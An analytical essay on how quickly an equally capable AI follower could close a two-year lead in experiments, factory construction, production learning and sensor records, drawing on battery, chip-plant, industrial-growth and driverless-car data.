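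This suggests that an incumbent's failures could be worth more than Luuk's formula implies, because even a superintelligent agent needs data to recognise an unpromising test. If only the incumbent knows what failed in a field, an equally intelligent follower might choose much worse tests at first. DeBardeleben adds that a failed test helps later researchers only if someone recorded the circumstances and the uncertainty.

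The follower may repeat the incumbent's mistakes. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that the answers converged on similar ideas. If the incumbent and the follower have similar ideas, the follower will tend to explore the same dead ends but also find the same successes.

### Tests that take years

Some tests are slow because they measure what happens over a long time. For batteries, old data can shorten the wait. If a battery lasts 1,000 charge-discharge cycles and each cycle takes two hours, a full test takes 83 days. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, predicted the lifetimes of new designs from the first 50 cycles, which would take about four days at that rate.

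They trained the method only on public data from small cells of different designs, then tested it on 123 large cells from a battery manufacturer. They divided the large cells into 37 groups, measured about half of the cells for 50 cycles, and used these measurements to predict every group's average lifetime, with an average error of 7.2 percent. Because the training data were public, a follower could have done the same without the incumbent's help.

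Zhang and colleagues also calculate that their method would cut the time needed to test all 123 cells from 1,333 days to 33. Part of that saving depends on the equipment being able to test only eight cells at a time. With enough equipment to test every cell at once, the method would cut testing from 83 days to four. The average error is also a poor guide to rare early failures, and continuous cycling doesn't capture how a battery ages in a vehicle that is parked most of the time.

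Other tests last much longer. Engineers commonly design power station steels to carry a load at high temperature for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. Under these conditions the metal slowly stretches, a process called creep. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science kept one steel specimen under load for more than 40 years.

Medical follow-up can take just as long. A large international trial compared five years of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, with ten. Most of the extra reduction in deaths from the longer treatment appeared more than ten years after diagnosis. No researchers, however intelligent, could have observed this in two years, though a good enough model of the disease might have predicted it.

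Accelerated testing tries to avoid the wait by making the material age faster. For many chemical processes, engineers use the Arrhenius equation to calculate how much heat speeds up ageing:

A = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

A is the speed-up, and the two temperatures are in kelvin. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 25 to 85 °C makes ageing about 96 times as fast, so 38 days in an oven cause as much ageing as ten years of use.

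Small errors in E greatly change the result. If the true value is 0.5, the speed-up is only 26, and the same 38 days represent less than three years. Engineers can estimate E by testing at several high temperatures at once and extending the trend down to normal temperature. They can do this faster with more ovens and more accurately with better analysis.

The extrapolation fails if heat changes the process itself. A plastic that softens at 80 °C may fail in the oven in a way it never would at room temperature. The more dangerous error is to miss a slow process that causes failures in normal use but barely appears in a short, hot test. For example, short creep tests overestimated the long-term strength of some high-chromium steels for power stations because the metal's structure degraded over many years. Engineers later had to lower the allowed loads.

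Doctors have a similar problem when they use an early sign as a substitute for a later outcome. In the 1980s they gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths in a clinical trial.

A follower can check its quick tests of common materials against published records, as Zhang and colleagues did for batteries. An incumbent's advantage is greatest for new alloys and drugs, because only an incumbent that has finished long-term tests of them can make this check.

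### How much of a two-year lead a follower could recover

These experiments allow a rough estimate of how long an equally intelligent follower would need to repeat two years of the incumbent's tests. Suppose the follower already has a working laboratory, can use public data but none of the incumbent's, and never discovers an entirely different solution. Suppose also that its choice of tests either saves no rounds or cuts them by three-eighths, as in the earlier example where 15 rounds replaced 24.

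For short reactions, the assumed pace is one round a month for the incumbent, the average in the protein experiment, and one a week for the follower, as in Singh and colleagues' work. For batteries, the incumbent is assumed to have taken 13 weeks per round, including a week to build the cells. The follower takes two weeks for most rounds by predicting lifetimes, then runs one full test on its final design. The last row is for a material that has to age for two years and has no trusted quick test.

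| Research programme | Incumbent's two years | Follower, same number of rounds | Follower, three-eighths fewer rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reactions | 24 rounds | 24 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Battery lifetime | 8 rounds | 27 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Two-year ageing test | 1 round | 104 weeks | 104 weeks |

On these assumptions, the follower recovers at least about three-quarters of the lead in the first two programmes within roughly six months, and none of the lead in the third. Most of the gain comes from shorter rounds. In the first row, they save 80 weeks, and cutting the number of rounds saves only nine more.

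The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast the incumbent worked. If it had also run one round of short reactions a week for the whole two years, it would have finished 104 rounds. The follower would then need 104 weeks to repeat them, or 65 weeks if it could skip three-eighths of them. A follower catches up quickly with an incumbent that started with slow laboratories or weak AI, but an incumbent that was fast and capable from the start keeps most of its lead in experimental results, unless those results leak.

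A product that needs all three programmes takes at least as long as the slowest one. The follower could shorten the total by starting a two-year ageing test on a hundred candidate materials on the first day. While the test runs, it would use the faster programmes to decide which of the materials it needs. If the best material is among the hundred, the follower loses no extra time. If not, it must start another two-year test or build with a material whose long-term behaviour it can only predict.

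## Industrial records of building factories and gaining production experience

A follower that has caught up on test results still has to build facilities to use them. Sytsma's growth model assumes that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years, based on ordinary commercial projects. In the model, these times determine how quickly a hardware lead fades.

Sytsma cites two sources on chip plants, including Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* (2025), which reports typical construction times from Exyte, an engineering company that designs and builds such plants.

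| Region | Permits and design before construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Europe | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |

The other source is an announcement by the memory-chip maker Micron that Semiconductor Digest published in 2022. Micron broke ground on a plant in Idaho in September 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. In 2025 it delayed first output to 2027, almost five years after the groundbreaking. Neither source gives a figure of 6.5 years. The data-centre range comes from a law firm's timeline.

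The lower limit of 30 months for building a chip plant seems too high, since Exyte's figure for Taiwan is 19 months. TechSpot reports that one very large US-owned plant there took about 20 months. The model's fastest setting halves a hardware gap in 1.9 years, so it may somewhat overstate how long a hardware lead would last against a follower that builds at Taiwanese speed.

With construction times this long, a two-year head start may not have produced much by the time the follower reaches parity. An incumbent that began a plant on the US schedule two years before parity would still be 14 months from finishing it. If the follower could build on the Taiwanese schedule, its plant would open only five months after the incumbent's. But if both built on the Taiwanese schedule, the incumbent's plant would already have been running for five months at parity, and the follower's would open two years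 after the incumbent's.

### Permits, queues and physical work

Permits explain only part of the difference between countries. The United States takes 19 months longer than Taiwan to build a factory, and 11 of those months fall after construction has started. Tom's Hardware attributes much of this to working hours, because Taiwanese crews, unlike American ones, build around the clock. Taiwanese builders also need fewer detailed drawings because they know the work well.

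McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* gives similar figures. Plants in China and Taiwan usually start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, compared with about 24 months in Europe and the United States. It treats permits as a minor cause of delay because builders can often apply for them during construction. A follower that plans well and runs crews on three shifts could probably match the Asian times in many places, if local authorities allow it.

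Finance delays projects too. A leading-edge chip plant costs more than $20 billion, and its owner spends most of that before selling any chips. In its announcement, Micron described near-term demand for memory as challenging, which gives a company a reason to slow construction. A follower that needs chips to compete with an incumbent would have little reason to wait for prices to recover.

The physical work is harder to shorten. According to Exyte, a chip plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour, and each of its roughly 2,000 production machines needs about 50 connections for power, water, gases and other supplies. To fit 35 million hours into 13 months of round-the-clock construction, a builder needs about 3,700 workers on site at any moment. Finishing in three months would take about 16,000. If they all worked in a large plant's cleanroom, which covers 40,000 square metres, each would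 have 2.5 square metres. Much of the work happens elsewhere, and a builder can assemble large sections off site, but at some point extra workers or robots get in each other's way.

Long delivery times are often a poor guide to how long something takes to make. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts with the detailed calculations behind the one-year doubling time, Binder gives the example of a large power transformer, which can take years to arrive even though the factory spends only about three months making it. The order spends the rest of the time waiting behind others.

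| Asset | Ordinary time | Fastest record, or time spent on the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | 38 months in the United States | 19 months in Taiwan, 13 of them construction |
| Large factory | 1 to 2 years of construction | 168 days for Tesla's Shanghai car plant |
| Data centre | 2 to 3 years | 122 days for xAI's first Memphis site |
| Large power transformer | Several years from order to delivery | 3 months in the factory |
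| Ship | Several years from order to delivery | 12 months to build the hull |

Binder leaves queues out of the growth calculation, which makes sense for a whole economy because an economy can build more transformer factories. But a single follower would have to deal with them. It could pay another buyer for its place in the queue and get a transformer in months. If the incumbent has already bought several years of output and won't sell, the follower has to build a transformer factory first.

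Giga Energy's *Data center construction guide* allows 12 to 24 months for constructing an ordinary data centre and 3 to 6 for testing, after design and permits. Giga Energy sells a faster alternative, so it has a reason to stress how slow the usual method is. In the fastest case, the AI company xAI says it got 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It moved into an empty factory and brought in mobile gas turbines, avoiding most of the construction and the wait for a grid connection. A follower could use the same shortcuts as long as suitable buildings and turbines are still for sale.

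About half of the respondents to the survey in Foley's *2026 Data Center Development Report* (2026) named energy supply as the greatest obstacle to building data centres. They expected construction costs, permits and supply chains to become less of a problem by 2030, and water to become more of one. FTI Consulting's *Speed to Compute* cites a Financial Times report that about 40 percent of the data centres due to open in 2026 were at risk of opening at least three months late. It also reports that 77 percent of the capacity under construction already has a committed user. A follower that wanted to rent a data centre would therefore probably find most of the new capacity taken, unless it could buy out the tenants.

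Binder expects that robot crews working day and night could put up factory buildings in three to six months. They would still have to wait for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure, and chemical plants would still have to condition their catalysts. Makers of biological drugs wait 30 to 60 days for cell cultures to grow. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, so a company that changes the first step of its process waits three months to see the finished result. But engineers can measure wafers partway through, and Binder assumes that AI could cut the production time to a third.

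### Whether faster building costs more

The theory of time compression diseconomies predicts that a follower pays more for the same plant if it builds it faster. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida tested this on 459 oil and gas investment projects worldwide from 1997 to 2010. They estimated each project's time-cost elasticity, the percentage change in cost for a one percent change in construction time.

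Building faster would have reduced the cost of 88 percent of the projects. Finishing one month sooner would have saved an average of $6.3 million per project, and Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida estimate the unrealised economies of faster building at more than 39 percent. The other 12 percent of the projects were already moving so fast that speeding them up would have raised their cost.

This conflicts with older research. Around 1970, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues asked managers how much more their innovation projects would have cost if finished sooner. The answers implied that speeding up projects was expensive, and economists relied on these estimates for decades.

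Both findings can be right, because cost probably falls and then rises as a project speeds up. Suppose a plant costs $5 million a month in wages, rent and interest until it opens, and nobody can finish it in under 12 months. Rushing adds $500 million divided by the number of months the project takes beyond 12. Finishing in 30 months then costs $178 million, and finishing in 22 months costs $160 million. But finishing in 16 months costs $205 million, and finishing in 13 months costs $565 million.

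If most companies take 30 months because they coordinate badly, a study of their records will find that faster projects cost less. But a manager who already has an efficient 22-month plan will correctly say that going faster would cost more. Mansfield's managers may have had such plans in mind. They were also describing the development of new products, where hurrying can mean starting one step before the results of the previous one are known.

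The oil and gas result is encouraging for a follower at parity, which could build the same plants faster and for less money if the incumbent built its first plants with ordinary human management. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that firms used time more efficiently if they had more experienced managers and spent more on research. An intelligent planner could partly make up for a lack of either. Larger firms and firms in rich, politically stable countries also used time more efficiently, but intelligence alone would not give a new AI system these advantages.

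The study offers little evidence about a follower that tries to build twice as fast as anyone has before. Its projects all ran at speeds that human organisations chose, and a saving of $6.3 million for one month doesn't imply a saving of $76 million for twelve. The study also can't fully separate the effect of speed from other differences between projects, since an easy site may be both quick and cheap to develop. The theoretical penalty could still be severe near the time floor.

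### How soon robot industry could double

Once robots can build more robots and factories, construction time also affects how fast their stock grows. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI labour.

Their first method divides the value of US manufacturing capital by the value manufacturing produces each year. They give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of annual output for 2022. Both figures must be in trillions, since single companies are larger than that, but the ratio is the same. At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They think better management by AI could make this two to four times as fast, so they estimate it would take roughly a year or less.

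The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as well as the most productive people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, makers have to build new factories just as quickly. Including the cost of these factories and of building them rapidly raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one year.

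Davidson and Hadshar trust the second method less. They suggest about a year in the main text but conclude with "a few years" in the appendix. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Neither method follows the whole supply chain. A robot factory needs steel, which needs ore and electricity, and the mines and power stations have to grow as well. Binder's input-output calculation includes them. If x is the list of every industry's yearly output and all output is reinvested, then

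x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here, for each unit of an industry's yearly output, A contains the materials used up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment and B the equipment needed. g is the fastest growth rate at which every industry can supply what the others need. Suppose an economy has one industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment to produce. That leaves 40 cents for new equipment, so g is 0.4/0.8, or 50 percent a year, and the economy doubles in just under 17 months.

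The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the equation for 398 US industries and then adds complications one at a time. The times below assume that factories run around the clock, as they might in wartime.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers to replace workers | 11 months |
| Poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 months |
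| Average delays of 6 months for buildings and 1 month for equipment | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

The estimates by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar agree fairly well, though they are not fully independent. Both use official American data on today's production methods, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both estimates also assume that robots can already do every physical job.

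The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Machinery now makes up 1.1 percent of US output and would have to reach about 17 percent to match that mix. Binder expects the change to take several years, so the first doubling of total production would also take several years. An incumbent that had spent its two years building machine tools would be well ahead of a follower that owned the same value of ordinary factories, since the follower would have to convert them first.

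Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chips could hold back the whole expansion. One doubted that chipmakers could double leading-edge output every year with present technology, and another thought the machines that print such chips might be especially hard to make in larger numbers. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment the economy would need, and that builders can make up for slow plant construction by starting more plants, but admitted not having studied this in detail. Starting more plants wouldn't give a follower any chips before the first one opened.

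Before either side has many robots, AI could also direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar suggest this might raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers by a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from people moving out of office jobs, then round down. The figures are rough, and the gains may overlap. But most of this improvement depends on intelligence rather than new factories and machinery, so a follower with access to a large workforce could get some of it soon after parity.

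### Whether the doubling time keeps falling

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the same resources can make twice as many robots, the growth rate doubles. In the industries they looked at, production usually had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. For robots, they expect one to five doublings.

The number of doublings it takes for the growth rate itself to double matters a great deal. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first nine take 5.25 years and the tenth takes six weeks. If it doubles after every doubling, the first nine take just under two years, and if it doubles after every five, they take seven.

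Davidson and Hadshar use organisms, which also build copies of themselves, to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could double in number. Some bacteria double within hours but may be too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies can double in days, and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. They conclude that the fastest robots might double in days or weeks.

They also check whether industry could grow that much. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times as many as companies have made so far. Even if the number of robots had to grow 100,000-fold for each tenfold fall in doubling time, growth to 100 trillion would reduce the doubling time to a few days.

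The comparison with rats shows that physics allows complex machines to copy themselves in weeks, but not that an industrial economy could do so. Rats get their materials ready-made from food, while an economy has to produce its materials and build power stations. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back the rest.

Construction delays may be an obstacle of this kind. Binder gives a simple model in which new capital, K, starts working only after a delay, L:

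dK/dt = a·K(t − L)

Here a is the amount of new capital that each unit of working capital makes per year. The stock grows at a rate g that satisfies g = a·e^(−gL). The table applies this equation to machines that would double in a year without any delay, and to machines ten times as productive.

| Delay before new capital works | Doubling time, today's machines | Doubling time, machines ten times as productive |
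|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 3.7 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 8.5 months |

With a six-month construction delay, a tenfold improvement in machines makes growth only about four times as fast. Cheaper robots therefore can't bring doubling times down to weeks unless construction also becomes much quicker. But if each side grows only from its own stock, a two-year lead would give the leader about 90 times the other side's stock at a doubling time of 3.7 months, compared with four times at one doubling a year.

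The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that better use of existing methods could bring the doubling time down to between four and eight months. Robot factories wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs, and owners could install cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Some older methods would become attractive again if labour cost almost nothing. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton of steel. Some of the inputs to this estimate are weak. For example, the limits on how far engineers could reduce the cost of each type of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

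Old methods are public, so they would help a follower as much as an incumbent. They would also let the follower start with simpler factories and equipment that it can build or buy quickly.

### Learning by producing

Factories also get better with practice. A learning curve describes how the cost of each unit falls as a producer's total past output grows:

c = c₁·n^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, n the number made so far and b a constant. If b is 0.32, cost falls by 20 percent every time total output doubles, so it halves after about three doublings.

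Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated learning curves for memory chips, using quarterly data on individual firms for seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. Within a generation, costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. Firms learned about a third as much from one more chip made by a rival as from one more of their own, whether or not the rival was in the same country.

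The table shows how much more each chip would cost a follower than an incumbent if both were on this curve. The last column counts each of the other side's chips as a third of one's own.

| Incumbent's past output relative to the follower's | Follower's extra cost, learning only from its own output | Follower's extra cost, learning from both |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 56% | 22% |
| 20 times | 162% | 37% |
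| 100 times | 340% | 41% |

If the follower learns from rivals, its extra cost never exceeds about 42 percent, however much the incumbent has produced, but without that learning the extra cost has no limit. So secrecy matters more to an incumbent with a huge production record than to one only slightly ahead.

The firms Irwin and Klenow studied learned from each other in a fairly open industry, where engineers changed jobs and equipment makers sold to several competitors. An AI incumbent that made its own machines and employed no people would probably leak less knowledge. But an equally intelligent follower might learn more from whatever did leak, especially if it could buy and examine the incumbent's products.

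Intelligence could also change how much each side learns from its own production. A system that learned ten times as much from every unit would match one that had produced ten times as many. With b at 0.32, its costs would be about half as high but would still fall by 20 percent with each further doubling. At parity, both sides learn at this faster rate. As with early experiments, the incumbent will have learned less from chips it made when it was less intelligent, unless it kept records detailed enough to analyse again.

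Factories could avoid some of the trial and error they learn from if they understood their processes better. An engineer who understands bridges can often build one correctly the first time, while a less knowledgeable builder needs several attempts. But a factory can learn how a particular machine drifts on humid days only by running it or one like it, so a follower would need at least some production of its own.

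Producers can also lose the experience they have gained. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Lanier Benkard (2000) studied the labour Lockheed needed to build each of its L-1011 airliners. The hours per aircraft fell as production grew, then rose again after Lockheed cut output in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39 percent of its accumulated experience each year. If an incumbent and a follower both lost experience at this rate and produced the same amount each year, only 8 percent of the gap in their experience would remain after five years.

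An AI system would probably forget much less. Workers held some of Lockheed's knowledge, and they left or changed jobs when production fell. An AI system can store what it learns and copy it to every robot it runs. This would benefit both the incumbent and its challengers, but the incumbent would benefit more because it would have more experience to preserve. Benkard's result is therefore stronger evidence that a human manufacturer's lead would fade than that an AI incumbent's would.

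Experience loses more of its value when the product changes. Benkard found that Lockheed's experience with one version of the airliner carried over only partly to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips significantly helped with the next in only two of the seven generations. A better memory wouldn't prevent this loss, because old experience may not apply to the new product. A more intelligent producer might still find more of it that applies.

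The commercial value of being early also depends on the chip generation. McKinsey Global Institute notes that the Asian companies that built 28-nanometre chip plants when the technology was new could charge high prices at first. They have since improved their yields (the share of chips that work) and paid off much of their equipment. A company building the same kind of plant today faces competitors with these advantages. But the institute calculates that a subsidy of about half the investment would cut the cost of a wafer from a new German plant from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan. A rich backer could afford to give a follower this support.

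A follower might do better to skip the incumbent's current generation and build its first plant for the next one. Both would then start with little experience of the new process. The incumbent could still use the output of its older plants in the meantime, and if its builders and suppliers are already in place, it could open its new plant first.

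## Observations of deployed sensors and the records they leave

A follower can build a network to match that of an incumbent that deployed its sensors two years earlier, but it can't recover the incumbent's record of those two years. That record matters more for forecasting slow changes, while finding submarines depends more on having working sensors in the right places today.

### What a long record contains

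The longest series of direct measurements of carbon dioxide in the air comes from Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began it in March 1958, according to *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, a data page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Keeling was the first to recognise that the level in the Northern Hemisphere peaks every May and falls as plants grow, and that it also rises from year to year. The 2026 peak was 432 parts per million, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million*. In April 1958, the level was under 320, Scientific American reports.

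That is an average rise of about 1.7 parts per million a year. But between July 2025 and July 2026 the monthly average rose by only 1.25, from 427.87 to 429.12. A follower with just those two readings would underestimate the long-run rate by about a quarter.

Statistics gives a rough idea of how quickly this kind of disadvantage fades. Suppose both sides take readings at the same steady rate, and each reading has an independent random error. The error in an estimated average then falls with the square root of the length of the record, T. The error in an estimated trend falls faster, in proportion to

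T^(−3/2)

A longer record improves the estimate of a trend by adding readings and spreading them over more time. The table compares an incumbent with a follower that starts measuring two years later, at parity.

| Years after parity | Follower's error in the average, relative to the incumbent's | Follower's error in the trend, relative to the incumbent's | Sensors the follower needs to match the trend |
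|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times | 5.2 times | 27 times as many |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 times as many |
| 10 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times as many |

The figures in the last column are too favorable, because a dry year lowers the water in every well in a region. The 27 wells therefore share much of the same error, and drilling more wouldn't remove it.

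A follower can sometimes reconstruct the past from traces it left, which scientists call proxies. Bubbles of old air in Antarctic ice extend the carbon dioxide record back about 800,000 years. But air keeps mixing through the snow for years before the ice seals it in, so each bubble holds a blend of air from different times. If Keeling had never set up his instrument, later scientists could still have recovered the rise since 1958 from ice. They could not have recovered the seasonal cycle over Hawaii or how it has changed since then, because even reasoning that gets more out of a bubble can't separate months of air that have already mixed.

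A record also depends on somebody keeping the instruments running. In 1963, federal budget cuts threatened the Mauna Loa programme, and Keeling had to appeal to the National Science Foundation to save it. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) quotes his later remark that such programmes have no particular priority with funders, even though their main value lies in continuity. When the volcano erupted in November 2022, lava cut off the observatory's road and electricity. According to NOAA, staff installed solar panels and resumed some measurements in 2023. Funding cuts, natural disasters or sabotage could also interrupt an incumbent's private record.

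NOAA was a kind of follower, since it began measuring at Mauna Loa in 1974, 16 years after Keeling. It lost little by starting late because Scripps published its data. Most long environmental records are also public, so an AI follower would start with them and lack only the two years of data that the incumbent collected privately.

Health records are hard to reconstruct. The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 with 5,209 adults in one Massachusetts town. Its doctors examined them every two years and tracked who developed heart disease, which showed that high blood pressure and high cholesterol come before it. A researcher today could still sequence participants' genes, which have hardly changed, and test any blood that the study froze. But nobody can now measure what a participant's blood pressure was at 40, and surviving participants remember their old habits poorly.

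Instead of tracking one group for 20 years, a follower could examine people aged 40, 50 and 60 at once, which takes weeks. But this mixes up the effects of age with differences between generations, such as how many people smoked when they were young. For a new exposure, a follower has no substitute for the incumbent's records. If the incumbent fitted 100,000 people with a new implant two years ago and examined them beforehand, a follower could examine the same people now, but it would have no measurements from before the operation.

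The value of a record is also hard to predict. American spy satellites photographed much of the world in the 1960s to look for missiles and airfields. After the government released the pictures in 1995, archaeologists used them to find ancient settlements that ploughs and reservoirs had since destroyed. This uncertainty gives an incumbent a reason to store everything, though most of what it stores will probably never matter.

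### How much more data improves predictions

Most sensor data is less precious than this, because the system wants it only to predict what will happen next. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied how well Amazon forecast its retail sales. They separated two kinds of data, the number of products N and the number of time periods T for which each product had been on sale. In theory, relative forecast error should shrink in proportion to

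1/√N + 1/√T

If the theory is right, tracking more products can't make up for a short history. A follower that has tracked a million products for four weeks has four times as many data points as an incumbent that has tracked 10,000 products for 100 weeks. But the formula gives the follower an error of 0.501, about 4.6 times the incumbent's 0.11.

In Amazon's data, forecasts for a product improved as its history grew, with diminishing returns, while adding more products to a category made almost no difference. This suggests that a follower may struggle to replace two years of readings by deploying many sensors at once. But in the working version of the paper, Bajari and colleagues found that Amazon's forecasts improved over the years even after allowing for history length and number of products, which suggests that better models helped too. A follower at parity has models as good as the incumbent's,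 so it starts with that part of the improvement.

Search engines provide some evidence about the value of old data. In 2017, the economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker reported little evidence that results became less accurate when regulators pressed search engines to keep their logs for a shorter time. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi, using data from Yahoo, found that results for a query improve as more people search for it, and improve faster when the engine has more data on each user's past searches. These findings are compatible, since an engine that gains from many recent searches may lose little when it deletes older ones.

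Ehsan Valavi and colleagues measured the effect of age more directly by training a model on Reddit posts to predict the next word. After seven years, 100 megabytes of text were only as useful as 50 megabytes of fresh text. At that rate, the incumbent's first readings would lose about 18 percent of their value in two years. Data about street layouts or enemy tactics might age much faster, and data about the strength of steel much more slowly.

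A power law shows why a large lead in data can give a small lead in performance. Suppose the error of a prediction is

E = 1% + 10% × D^(−0.5)

D is the amount of data, and 1 percent is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The incumbent has ten times as much data as the follower in every row.

| Follower's data | Incumbent's data | Follower's error | Incumbent's error | Gap in percentage points |
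|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11.0% | 4.2% | 6.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.10% | 1.03% | 0.07 |

The follower's avoidable error, the part above 1 percent, is 3.2 times the incumbent's in every row. But the gap between them shrinks tenfold with each row, and by the last one it would rarely affect a decision. With an exponent of −0.1 instead of −0.5, the follower's avoidable error would be only 26 percent larger than the incumbent's. The incumbent would also find it harder to pull ahead, since halving its own avoidable error would take about 1,000 times as much data instead of four times.

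As with experiments, a tenfold lead in data shrinks if both sides collect at the same pace. Suppose the incumbent has 20 months of readings and the follower has two. After 18 more months they have 38 and 20, and with the exponent at −0.5 the follower's avoidable error is only 38 percent larger than the incumbent's. To keep a tenfold lead, the incumbent would have to keep collecting ten times as fast, which takes ten times as many sensors.

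### Driverless cars

The American companies Tesla and Waymo rely on different kinds of data. Tesla sells cars with cameras and a driving program, FSD (Supervised), that requires a human driver to stay ready to take over. The Next Web reports that Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with the program by May 2026. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, runs a much smaller fleet of taxis equipped with detailed maps, cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

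| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' supervised miles | None | More than 10 billion by May 2026 |
| Miles with no human driver | 271.3 million through June 2026 | Nearly 2 million through September 2026 |
| Public taxi service without a driver or monitor on board | Since 2020 | Since January 2026 |
| Injury crashes per million driverless miles | 0.67, against 3.77 for human drivers | Too few miles for a useful rate |

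Waymo's figures come from its own safety page. Tesla's driverless mileage comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the company. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether this includes trips with a human supervisor.

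An independent study supports Waymo's safety record. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

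Tesla's record is much harder to judge. Motorhead counts 24 driverless incidents in federal crash reports through September, or about one every 80,000 miles, but these reports include very minor bumps. The post mentions one driverless crash that put someone in the hospital. A fleet with Waymo's rate would have about 1.3 injury crashes over the same distance, so a count this small can't show which system is safer.

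*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an estimate that Tesla's earlier taxi service crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate, but a human monitor was on board for most of those miles.

Tesla's figures for its customers' cars are no substitute. They show one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, rejects the comparison, noting among other things in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car in it is more than 12 years old. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety document for regulators, gives major collision rates for supervised driving that are 40 to 69 percent lower than for Teslas driven by hand, a 1.7-fold to 3.2-fold difference. In both comparisons, a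 human was there to catch the program's mistakes.

Tesla had about 37 times Waymo's mileage but reached driverless service more than five years after Waymo. Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, first suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough for safe driverless operation and later raised the figure to 10 billion, according to Electrek. Part of the problem is probably that a supervised mile records less than a driverless one, which shows the whole outcome. When a driver grabs the wheel, the car records that something was wrong, but not what the program would have done next.

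The large fleet does have an advantage with rare events. If a situation arises once every 10 million miles, Tesla's customers have met it about 1,000 times and Waymo's taxis about 27 times. Waymo uses simulation to address this gap. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that nobody can find every rare case on the road, and that a good simulator has to let the surrounding traffic react to what the car does. It also calls lidar and radar indispensable, though Waymo has paid for both and so has an interest in that conclusion.

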